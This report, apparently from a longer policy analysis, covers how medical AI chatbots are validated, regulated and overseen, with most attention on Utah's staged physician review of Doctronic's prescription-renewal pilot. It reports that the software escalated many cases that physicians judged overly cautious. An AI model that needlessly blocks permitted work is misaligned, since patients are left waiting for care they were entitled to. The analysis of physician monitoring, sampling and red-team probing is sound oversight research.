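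Adults who use ChatGPT can choose someone in advance to be notified if the user seems to be at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that automated monitoring looks for serious signs of self-harm and "specially trained people" review what it finds. If the reviewers agree there is a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the chosen person a short notice that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. The feature doesn't cover dangerous advice about chest pain or medication.

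Even a good screening program helps fewer patients when calls go unanswered. If clinicians recognise all 90 unsafe conversations that the software flagged and reach between 42% and 69% of those patients, they speak to between 38 and 62 of the 100 people affected. A service can reach more patients by confirming a phone number and an emergency contact before the first conversation. It should also show emergency instructions as soon as software detects a danger sign, because the clinician may never get through. Sona, for example, showed crisis numbers when a user's questionnaire answers suggested a risk.

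## Limiting deployment to validated clinical products

Review and screening can begin only after the chatbot has written something, and a clinician who finds a bad answer may not reach the patient in time. A health system can do much of the checking earlier by offering only clinical products that have passed validation for a stated use, population and version. Clinicians then spend most of their oversight time evaluating the product and much less reviewing individual conversations.

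Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its clinicians would:

1. define the intended use, including which patients it is for, which decisions it may make and when it must hand over to a person
2. test the product on that use before release
3. fix the version, including the language model, its instructions and the sources it draws on
4. monitor real conversations, for example by sampling and screening
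5. retest after any change that could affect the answers

National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* mentions four ways to test the software before release: trying it on past patients' information, running it without letting its output affect care, asking clinicians to review its answers, and conducting a clinical study.

Testing takes the same time however many people use the product, which is the main advantage of this approach. Reading 3,000 test transcripts takes about 250 hours, while reviewing all of Doctronic's conversations would take 25,000 hours every week. But the test is informative only if its conversations resemble real ones and reviewers notice the errors. The hospital also has to repeat the test for each new version, so weekly updates would require 250 hours of reading every week.

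### What a validation claim must state

A hospital learns almost nothing from the phrase "clinically validated" on its own. A useful claim states:

- what the product does and which requests it should decline
- who took part in the test, including their ages and languages, and whom the researchers excluded
- the exact version
- what the researchers compared it with, such as web search, a clinic visit or no care
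- how they defined a serious error, how often they found one and how uncertain that rate is
- who ran the test and who paid for it

For example, a company might report that two outside physicians found no serious errors in 600 conversations between version 2.1 of its chatbot and English-speaking adults who take insulin once a day. The hospital could conclude that the serious error rate is probably below 0.5%, and that the claim doesn't cover Spanish speakers, pregnant women or version 2.2. It can also be unclear which version a research result applies to, because developers may change the model during a study, as AMIE's did halfway through the Boston study.

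### Grades of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that is furthest from real care.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style benchmark | The model has medical knowledge | Whether patients can describe their problem or use the answer |
| Simulated patients | The model can gather facts over several messages | How real people leave things out or misread advice |
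| Real users, invented cases | People make better decisions with the chatbot | The effects of pain, fear and cost |
| Clinical trial | Patients do better than a comparison group | Rare harms, and faults in later versions |
| Monitoring in use | Rare errors, new kinds of user, faults after an update | What would have happened without the chatbot |

Monitoring comes last because it requires a released product. It covers more patients over a longer time than a trial does, but it can't replace a trial, because a trial with a comparison group can show that the chatbot caused an improvement.

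### Good models, poor results with users

The Oxford study that Stillson cites, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), shows why this order matters. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

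The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

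In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Users then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 users gave only part of the necessary information in their first message, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent: when two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

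Two cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these results. The researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

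The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. More recent tests of ChatGPT-5.5 on written questions can't show whether they would, because no patient had to describe the problem or act on the answer. The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might take more care over the conversation, or less. The study is therefore good evidence that developers have to test chatbots with real users, though it is weak evidence of how much today's chatbots help.

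### Ada's symptom checker in Portugal

Stillson contrasts the Oxford study with one of a purpose-built product, Ada Health's symptom checker. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 1,470 adults who used the checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Users said where they planned to seek care, completed the symptom assessment and read a report with likely conditions and recommendations. They then stated their plans again before seeing links for booking an appointment.

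The researchers checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed people who had none. Three senior physicians, who didn't know what Ada had advised, judged what level of care each visit had needed. Ada had given the most appropriate advice on urgency in 77% of 385 non-emergency cases. The share of people whose choice was appropriate rose from 29.8% in their initial plans to 64.4% when they sought care.

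Ada's advice may explain only a small part of that increase. Among the 363 people with ratings both before and after the report, the share of appropriate plans rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%, and the share of inappropriate plans barely changed. Most of the improvement came later, once people could see the booking links. A button for a same-day video appointment might have had much the same effect without any symptom checker. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the links. They also had no control group, so some people may have changed their plans because their symptoms changed.

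The safety results are encouraging but cover few patients. Of 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 chose other care. The physicians could rate 29 of these cases and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. The other two patients, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected wrist fracture, had chosen other care even though Ada recommended emergency care. The paper's discussion mentions a reduction in emergency visits, but in its results 13.4% of people had planned to use emergency care and 21.2% used it. The increase is not necessarily bad, because many of those visits were appropriate.

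The researchers could not find out what 749 of the 1,470 participants did. Several authors work for Ada, although a German ministry funded the study and a CUF team checked the statistics independently. The paper also cites a randomised trial by Kopka and colleagues, in which laypeople's accuracy in judging urgency rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a symptom checker. The trial is better evidence that such a product can improve decisions, though it took place outside clinical care.

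### What regulators have authorised

US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Some low-risk wellness products are exempt, and so is some software that helps professionals make decisions. A chatbot that advises patients can't use the exemption for professionals, but its maker can describe it as a wellness or information service. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added personalised wellness recommendations from generative AI in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before release, according to MedTech Dive. OpenAI says its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment.

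Supporters of this approach value its speed. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) welcomes the agency's lighter treatment of low-risk software and notes that the FDA still regulates riskier products, such as a contraception app. A chatbot is hard to place in either group because one conversation can cover both wellness tips and chest pain.

The FDA has cleared at least one patient-facing product that uses a language model. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, and that its maker calls it the first of its kind. It is available only by prescription. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, patients talk to it by voice or text, but the language model handles only the conversation. A fixed algorithm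 calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor sets, and the FDA put the product in the same category as drug dose calculators.

UpDoc shows how clinicians can oversee a product without reading each message, because the doctor's plan limits what the software can recommend. But the language model could still misunderstand a patient who says his glucose was "one eighteen", so the maker has to test the conversation as well as the calculation.

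The clearance does not cover chatbots that offer therapy or general medical advice. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression and recommended what evidence, monitoring and labelling it would need, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reports that the experts were also concerned about an over-the-counter version that patients could use without seeing a mental health professional.

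In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency would judge a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Makers would test a product's competence on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings, an approach the FDA (2026) compares to the training and evaluation of physicians.

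Two of the agency's questions in the paper matter particularly for chatbots. The first is whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice any less directive. The second is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would get products to patients sooner but leave more errors for transcript reviewers to find.

The paper creates no new requirements. The comment period closed in October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The agency's digital health director has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

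European rules also depend on what the maker says the software is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must generally assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. Great Britain's older regulations have long placed much health software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare compliance themselves. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed and are due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

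### How much evidence for how much autonomy

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, or PHTI, published a report in February 2026 on how much evidence clinical AI should need. It summarises a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies. The workshop considered software that manages high blood pressure and chatbots for mental health. PHTI divides blood pressure software into four levels:

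| Level | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Displays readings | Decides on treatment |
| Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change | Approves it |
| Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm | Steps in if a reading crosses a safety threshold |
| Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Nothing |

Participants wanted the evidence requirements to rise with the risk. PHTI cites randomised trials in which software at the two lower levels modestly improved care, and it treats them as support for moving to the higher levels. That is a large step, because clinicians in those trials still made or approved the decisions, and the results can't show what happens when no clinician does.

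The workshop also argued that researchers should compare AI with the care people actually receive. About 120 million American adults have high blood pressure and only one in four has it under control, so software could do better than current care without being perfect. This standard is fair for someone who would otherwise go untreated, but if a patient's doctor already manages her blood pressure well, the software should have to do at least as well as that doctor.

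For mental health, PHTI distinguishes general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps from products that deliver psychotherapy. It suggests that makers of psychotherapy products compare them with human therapists and keep records that let others trace the software's decisions. Suitable measures include changes in patients' symptoms and how well the chatbot handles crises. For both uses, participants wanted minimum safety standards that become stricter if harmful events increase.

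Many participants doubted that companies could run a randomised trial for every model version. PHTI therefore describes "principles-based validation", in which a company proves once that a method, such as its way of adjusting doses, is safe. The company would then only have to show that later products follow the method, and could update the underlying model without a full new application. This could work well for a fixed dosing algorithm like UpDoc's. It is riskier for the chatbot's conversations with patients, because a new model may interpret what patients say differently while following the same dosing rules.

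### Licensing AI like a clinician

Other researchers doubt that device rules suit a system that can discuss any illness. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would pass exams for specified skills and then complete a supervised "residency" at designated health systems. Its licence would state which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence.

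Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow and could switch the system off. The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report clinical results, and a board could order corrections or revoke the licence. The plan also addresses the complaint that review moves responsibility from developers to doctors. Clinicians and hospitals would be liable when the AI worked under close supervision or on riskier tasks, but developers would become liable as it gained independence.

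Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel support a similar scheme. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said an AI should score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period in a particular setting, such as a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI might qualify to take histories and recommend next steps there, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Its licence would last one or two years, and Congress would create a national office, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme.

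The exam would be the least informative part, because such questions predicted the UK results poorly. The supervised period is more promising, provided the AI works with real patients and the reviewers can detect its errors. An editorial on the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, notes the practical difficulty of deciding who is responsible for the AI and of finding regulators with enough expertise. A doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising, but a company could release a slightly different model under another name unless the licence also covered modified versions.

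How strict a licence is also depends on the board that issues it. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, would require a decision within 90 days. The board would need a two-thirds majority to adopt any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. Doctors who became worried about a type of product could therefore have most of the board on their side and still fail to restrict it.

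### Approval times and frequent updates

Developers object that approval takes too long while patients go without care. UpDoc's clearance was fairly quick. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) record, the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December, 85 days later. But the 85 days exclude the time spent gathering evidence, and UpDoc could rely on its similarity to an existing type of device. A chatbot that diagnoses any illness would probably take much longer to clear.

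Freezing a validated product's model version can keep patients on an inferior model. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a month, and an update would halve its serious error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. Each month of delay would then lead to ten additional serious errors. If the update instead contained a fault that raised the rate to 1%, releasing it untested would add 80 a month. Nobody knows beforehand whether an update will help or harm, so some delay for testing is worthwhile, but the test should be quick.

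Agreeing on the tests in advance can save time. UpDoc's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Such a plan lists changes a company can make without a new application and describes how it will test them. A hospital could also keep a standard set of test conversations, including emergencies, and run them on every version. Clinicians would then read only the answers that had changed in substance. A company that rents its language model from another developer also needs advance notice of updates, or the model may change before anyone has tested the new version.

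### Use outside the validated purpose

Patients ask about things a product isn't labeled for, as two did in the Boston study. Suppose 10% of a diabetes chatbot's conversations are about something else, and it makes a serious error in 2% of those but 0.1% of the ones about diabetes. Its overall serious error rate is then 0.29%, nearly three times the validated rate of 0.1%, and more than two-thirds of those errors occur in conversations that aren't about diabetes.

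The chatbot can decline such questions, but a flat refusal is dangerous if a man with diabetes mentions chest pain. Validation should therefore include questions the product isn't meant to answer and test whether it sends people to the right place. The FDA is considering the related problem of how to assess a chatbot whose conversations drift from giving information to telling people what to do.

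### Patients who choose another chatbot

A hospital can control which chatbots it offers, but patients can still ask ChatGPT. ECRI, a US non-profit organisation that evaluates medical technology, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It warned that patients and health workers rely on general-purpose chatbots that nobody has validated for medical use. The ranking reflects ECRI's judgement and doesn't measure how many people chatbots have harmed, but many people are exposed to the risk. PHTI cites an OpenAI estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations that indicate suicidal thoughts.

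Strict validation could even increase this use if it left patients with only a few narrow products. A woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor hasn't prescribed UpDoc may ask ChatGPT how much insulin to take. The workshop's participants suggested connecting general-purpose chatbots to clinical products. ChatGPT might then refer her to a validated service for the dose, but she would still need a doctor to prescribe the service.

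## Moving from full review to sampling in stages: the Utah pilots

An organisation can move in stages from reviewing every case to reading a sample. Under this staged release, physicians first approve every decision, then check decisions that have already taken effect, and eventually read only a sample. They review most closely at the start, when they know least about the software. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals, where the decision is narrow and the patient already takes the drug.

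Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend enforcement of state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office set out Doctronic's terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement is still titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service began in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Utah cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

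### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. He opens a free account with Doctronic, which must tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how he can complain to the state. The renewal then goes as follows:

1. An outside identity service confirms who he is, which also stops people from opening several accounts to collect extra pills.
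2. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with his identity. If it can't match them, the chatbot declines to help and gives him an email address for technical support.
3. Doctronic checks his Surescripts record for a newer prescription. If a doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The chatbot asks how he takes the drug and why, whether it works, and whether he has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about his other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
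5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
6. The prescription goes to the pharmacy he chooses, marked as AI-generated. In the first phase, a physician must approve it before it goes out.

The pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew each drug before they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

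The agreement originally listed 192 drugs, ranging from mild ones such as vitamin E and melatonin to the antidepressant sertraline and the blood thinner apixaban. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, which leaves 190. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The chatbot can't start a drug or change a dose.

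Doctors usually order periodic blood tests for patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, or spironolactone, a diuretic. Both drugs are on the list, so the state's claim that none of the listed drugs needs routine laboratory monitoring is overstated.

### The three phases

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
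| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the system's overall performance once a year.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The Office must still approve each move. The signed agreement and Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead give the threshold as a number of patients, while Becker's Hospital Review wrote in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class.

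Physicians review every case in phase two and at most 10% of cases in phase three. The agreement sets no deadline for the phase-two reviews, though the state told the medical board that they would take place soon after the prescription. A deadline matters because a physician who reviews a case the same day may be able to cancel the prescription before the patient collects it.

Counting by group makes the first phase considerably stronger because rarer and riskier drugs can't advance on the results of common ones. If one patient in 100 renewed apixaban, the first 250 patients would include only two or three who took it, yet the original rule would have let apixaban advance with the other drugs. Counting by group also takes more of physicians' time. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if these are also the groups, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every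 group has advanced. At 5 minutes each, that takes about 188 hours, compared with 21 hours for 250.

Grouping drugs can still hide differences between those in the same group. The cardiovascular group contains dozens of drugs, and a few popular blood pressure pills and statins could account for most of its 250 prescriptions.

### The first five months

Doctronic had little evidence about renewals before the launch. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent care telehealth visits, in which the software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The visits involved identifying new problems, while a renewal requires judging whether an existing treatment still suits the patient.

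In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| The software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
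|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate | 19 | 9, where escalation was overly cautious |

Without prior review, about six requests in 100 would have gone to the pharmacy even though a physician wanted more information first. Wanting a blood test, for example, doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that disagreements were rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Office had heard of no serious safety incidents from the company or the public.

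These percentages are imprecise because they come from a sample that Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes as small. The pilot was still in phase one, which the original rule would normally limit to 250 patients. If there were 200 requests, the software recommended renewal in about 144, and the true rate of agreement could be between 85% and 95%.

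Fierce Healthcare also notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, whose employer benefits if they agree with the software. Even if they were fair, they judged each renewal on information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the patient hadn't mentioned. A better test would have outside physicians interview some of the patients and decide before seeing the software's recommendation.

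In March, Stanford Law School wrote that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the findings. Utah has since published the May results and started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. That would make 91% look better, because software can't agree with both physicians when they disagree with each other. The slides give no figures for this comparison and no results from the independent review.

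According to the status page, outside testers also looked for ways to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled substances. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of them will be measured in later phases. Users and pharmacists had praised the service for being available around the clock, supporting several languages and making it convenient to reauthorise prescriptions.

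### How much physician time sampling would save

The May percentages suggest how much physician time phase three would take. Suppose Doctronic received 10,000 renewal requests a month and a physician spent 5 minutes on each. Full review would take 833 hours a month. Under phase three, the software would renew 7,200 prescriptions. Physicians would spend 30 to 60 hours reviewing 5–10% of those renewals and another 233 hours handling the 2,800 escalated requests.

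Phase three would therefore save about two-thirds of the physicians' time, and physicians would spend most of the remaining time on escalations. Doctronic could save about 72 more hours a month by eliminating overly cautious escalations. The state has said that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. That is sensible because a change that lets the software renew more prescriptions could also make it miss patients who need a physician.

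At the agreement rate in the May results, a physician would want more information about roughly 650 of the 7,200 renewals. The monthly sample would include only 32 to 65 of these. The other patients in this group would receive their drugs without anyone asking them for that information.

### Can the first two phases catch a rare error?

If the software makes a serious error in one of every 500 renewals, the chance that none occurs among the first 250 is about 61%, so the pilot would probably finish phase one without a serious error. By the end of phase two, after 1,250 cases, the chance of having had none falls to about 8%. Physicians are therefore likely to find more rare errors in phase two than in phase one, but by then a faulty prescription can reach the pharmacy before a physician sees it.

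These figures assume that physicians recognise every error. If they miss 40% of errors, the chance that they find none is 74% after 250 cases and 22% after 1,250. Even if they miss none, finding no errors in 1,250 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.24%, or about 17 serious errors in 7,200 monthly renewals.

The new rule helps a great deal if errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose all the errors involve drugs that prevent blood clots, and those drugs make up 4% of renewals. An overall error rate of one in 500 then means a rate of one in 20 within that group. Physicians who review 250 of the group's prescriptions would expect to see 12 or 13 errors, whereas under the original rule they might well have seen none. If errors are spread evenly, each group still has a 61% chance of getting through its first 250 prescriptions without an error.

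In phase three, an error rate of one in 500 would mean about 14 errors among 7,200 renewals a month. A 5% sample would have a 49% chance of missing all of them, and a 10% sample would have a 24% chance. A fault that first appeared in phase three could therefore continue for months before a reviewer read an affected case.

### What should stop or reverse a phase

Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks but gives no numbers for them. They include the share of requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase three adds customer satisfaction and the speed of renewals. None of these directly measures harm, and a benchmark for approvals could reward a company for approving too many requests.

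The Office can end the pilot at any time for any reason. It can also demand a plan if Doctronic breaks the terms, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. These powers are broad, but after a bad result the Office would have to decide, perhaps under pressure from the company, whether the result was bad enough to act on. Numerical limits that both sides accept in advance would make that decision easier.

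A reasonable rule would return a medication group to sign-off after one serious error, until physicians had found the cause. If the true error rate were one in 500, the rule would have about an 86% chance of taking effect during the 1,000 cases of phase two. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 10%. The rule would usually return a dangerous system to sign-off and leave a very safe one alone. Occasional false alarms would take some physician time, but letting a dangerous fault continue would be much worse.

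The state also needs a trigger for harm that reviewers don't see. Doctronic must report complaints and any bad outcome it becomes aware of, but the agreement doesn't require it to contact patients after a renewal to ask how they are. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate over six months may never connect this with the renewal, and the company may not either. Sending every patient a short message after 30 days and calling those who report problems would find some of these cases.

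Updates are another reason to go back a phase. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep" in a commentary that TechTarget describes. Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the company may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's proposal describes regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes, but nothing in the agreement restarts the count of cases after an update. The software that physicians sample in phase three could therefore differ considerably from what they approved in phase one. For a major change, Doctronic should repeat at least part of phase one.

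### The medical board's demand and the state's reply

In its April letter asking for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Sampling is a poor way to find this problem because each renewal may look acceptable on its own. The limit on consecutive renewals addresses it more directly, provided the clinician reconsiders the treatment at the required visit.

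The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. It said the program already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. It also reminded the board that the board's role is advisory and criticised it for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

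The state had a good argument for continuing phase one, where the software could do little harm that a competent physician wouldn't catch. But the board mainly objected to renewals without a physician's authorisation, which begin in phase two, and the state did not show in its reply that those would be safe. It promised only that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety first. It gave no numerical standard for this, so the board had little reason to be reassured.

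Relations seem to have improved. The board has set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Office, and the state's slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group. Companies that propose new pilots must also pass a review by outside evaluators.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Mello also found the contract unclear on whether Doctronic would be accountable if a prescribing error injured a patient. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but it weakens professional discipline. The state promises not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against a clinician who doesn't deal directly with the patient, but only for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals.

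The Office's FAQ says that a licensed physician is responsible for every renewal and that the licensing standards are "untouched". The standards are still in force, but a physician who is responsible for thousands of renewals she never reads faces little risk of discipline from the licensing authority for them, which makes naming her much less of a safeguard.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should accept the liability that goes with it. The office therefore proposed removing the company's malpractice waiver and lifting the cap on damages for renewals. According to the FAQ, companies in the program may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. These changes make an injured patient more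 likely to receive compensation, though she would still have to prove her case.

Under the memorandum, some higher-risk drugs would never move entirely to sampling. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would then review the case twice a year. A worrying answer to the screening questions about bleeding would also send the request to a physician. The software could not automatically renew a short, tapering course of steroids. These rules suit risky drugs better than a count of 250 does, because a patient's risk can change long after the software has passed its test.

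### Legion, August AI, Nolla and Expect Fitness

Utah has since applied staged review to other companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April on Legion Health, whose chatbot can renew prescriptions for a limited set of psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October.

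| Company | What the AI does | Review at first | Review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric drugs | A physician approves every renewal | The AI may send renewals directly to the pharmacist |
| August AI | Renews long-term drugs for stable adults | A prescriber approves every renewal | Prescribers review renewals afterwards |
| Nolla Health | Scores and treats mild to moderate acne | Two physicians approve every prescription | Physicians review all cases afterwards, then at least 10% |
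| Expect Fitness | Drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems | A physical therapist reviews every plan | Depends on meeting benchmarks |

August AI's system also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, drug interactions and gaps in their past prescriptions. Like Doctronic and Legion, it can't start a drug or change a dose.

Nolla's pilot goes further, because its AI can choose a patient's first prescription. The patient sends photographs of their face from five angles, and the software scores the acne and selects a topical treatment. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Zach Boyd, the director of the Office, called acne comparatively low risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*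 (2026).

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets numerical criteria for moving to the next phase. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must never have missed a "hard stop", a condition that rules a patient out. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate in May would have fallen below that threshold, although the comparison is rough because physicians were judging different decisions. If physicians reviewing renewals agree with one another only about 91% of the time, a 95% threshold could block good software or encourage reviewers to approve doubtful cases.

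A perfect record on hard stops is limited evidence when few patients have them. Suppose Nolla treats 300 people and 15 of them have a condition that should rule them out. If the AI catches all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of such patients in the long run. Patients may also conceal a pregnancy or not know about it. The company could test the rules more thoroughly with a few hundred invented patients, but physicians would still need to check whether real patients answer the questions accurately.

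The FAQ requires Nolla and Expect Fitness to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. After a report, the automated process pauses immediately and full physician review resumes. Doctronic's signed agreement has no equivalent rule for reversing a phase, although the company's software handles blood thinners and heart drugs, which can do far more harm than an acne cream.

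The state's own reviewers may become the next bottleneck. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, each of which may need several rounds of revision. Utah has also signed agreements that let Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health test AI tools and report their findings. Intermountain's chief strategy officer, Dan Liljenquist, said at the October announcement that up to 40% of today's providers may have retired by 2035, according to KPCW. Those retirements would make automation more attractive but leave fewer clinicians to supervise the pilots.

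Doctronic's initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only with an extension from the Office. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to a year, while the FAQ says the state may grant two. If Doctronic handled 250 patients in its first five months and continued at that pace, it would need 25 months to reach the 1,250 that the original agreement requires before sampling. The initial term and one full extension total 24 months, so unless demand grows, the state may have to decide on the program's future before it has seen how phase three works.
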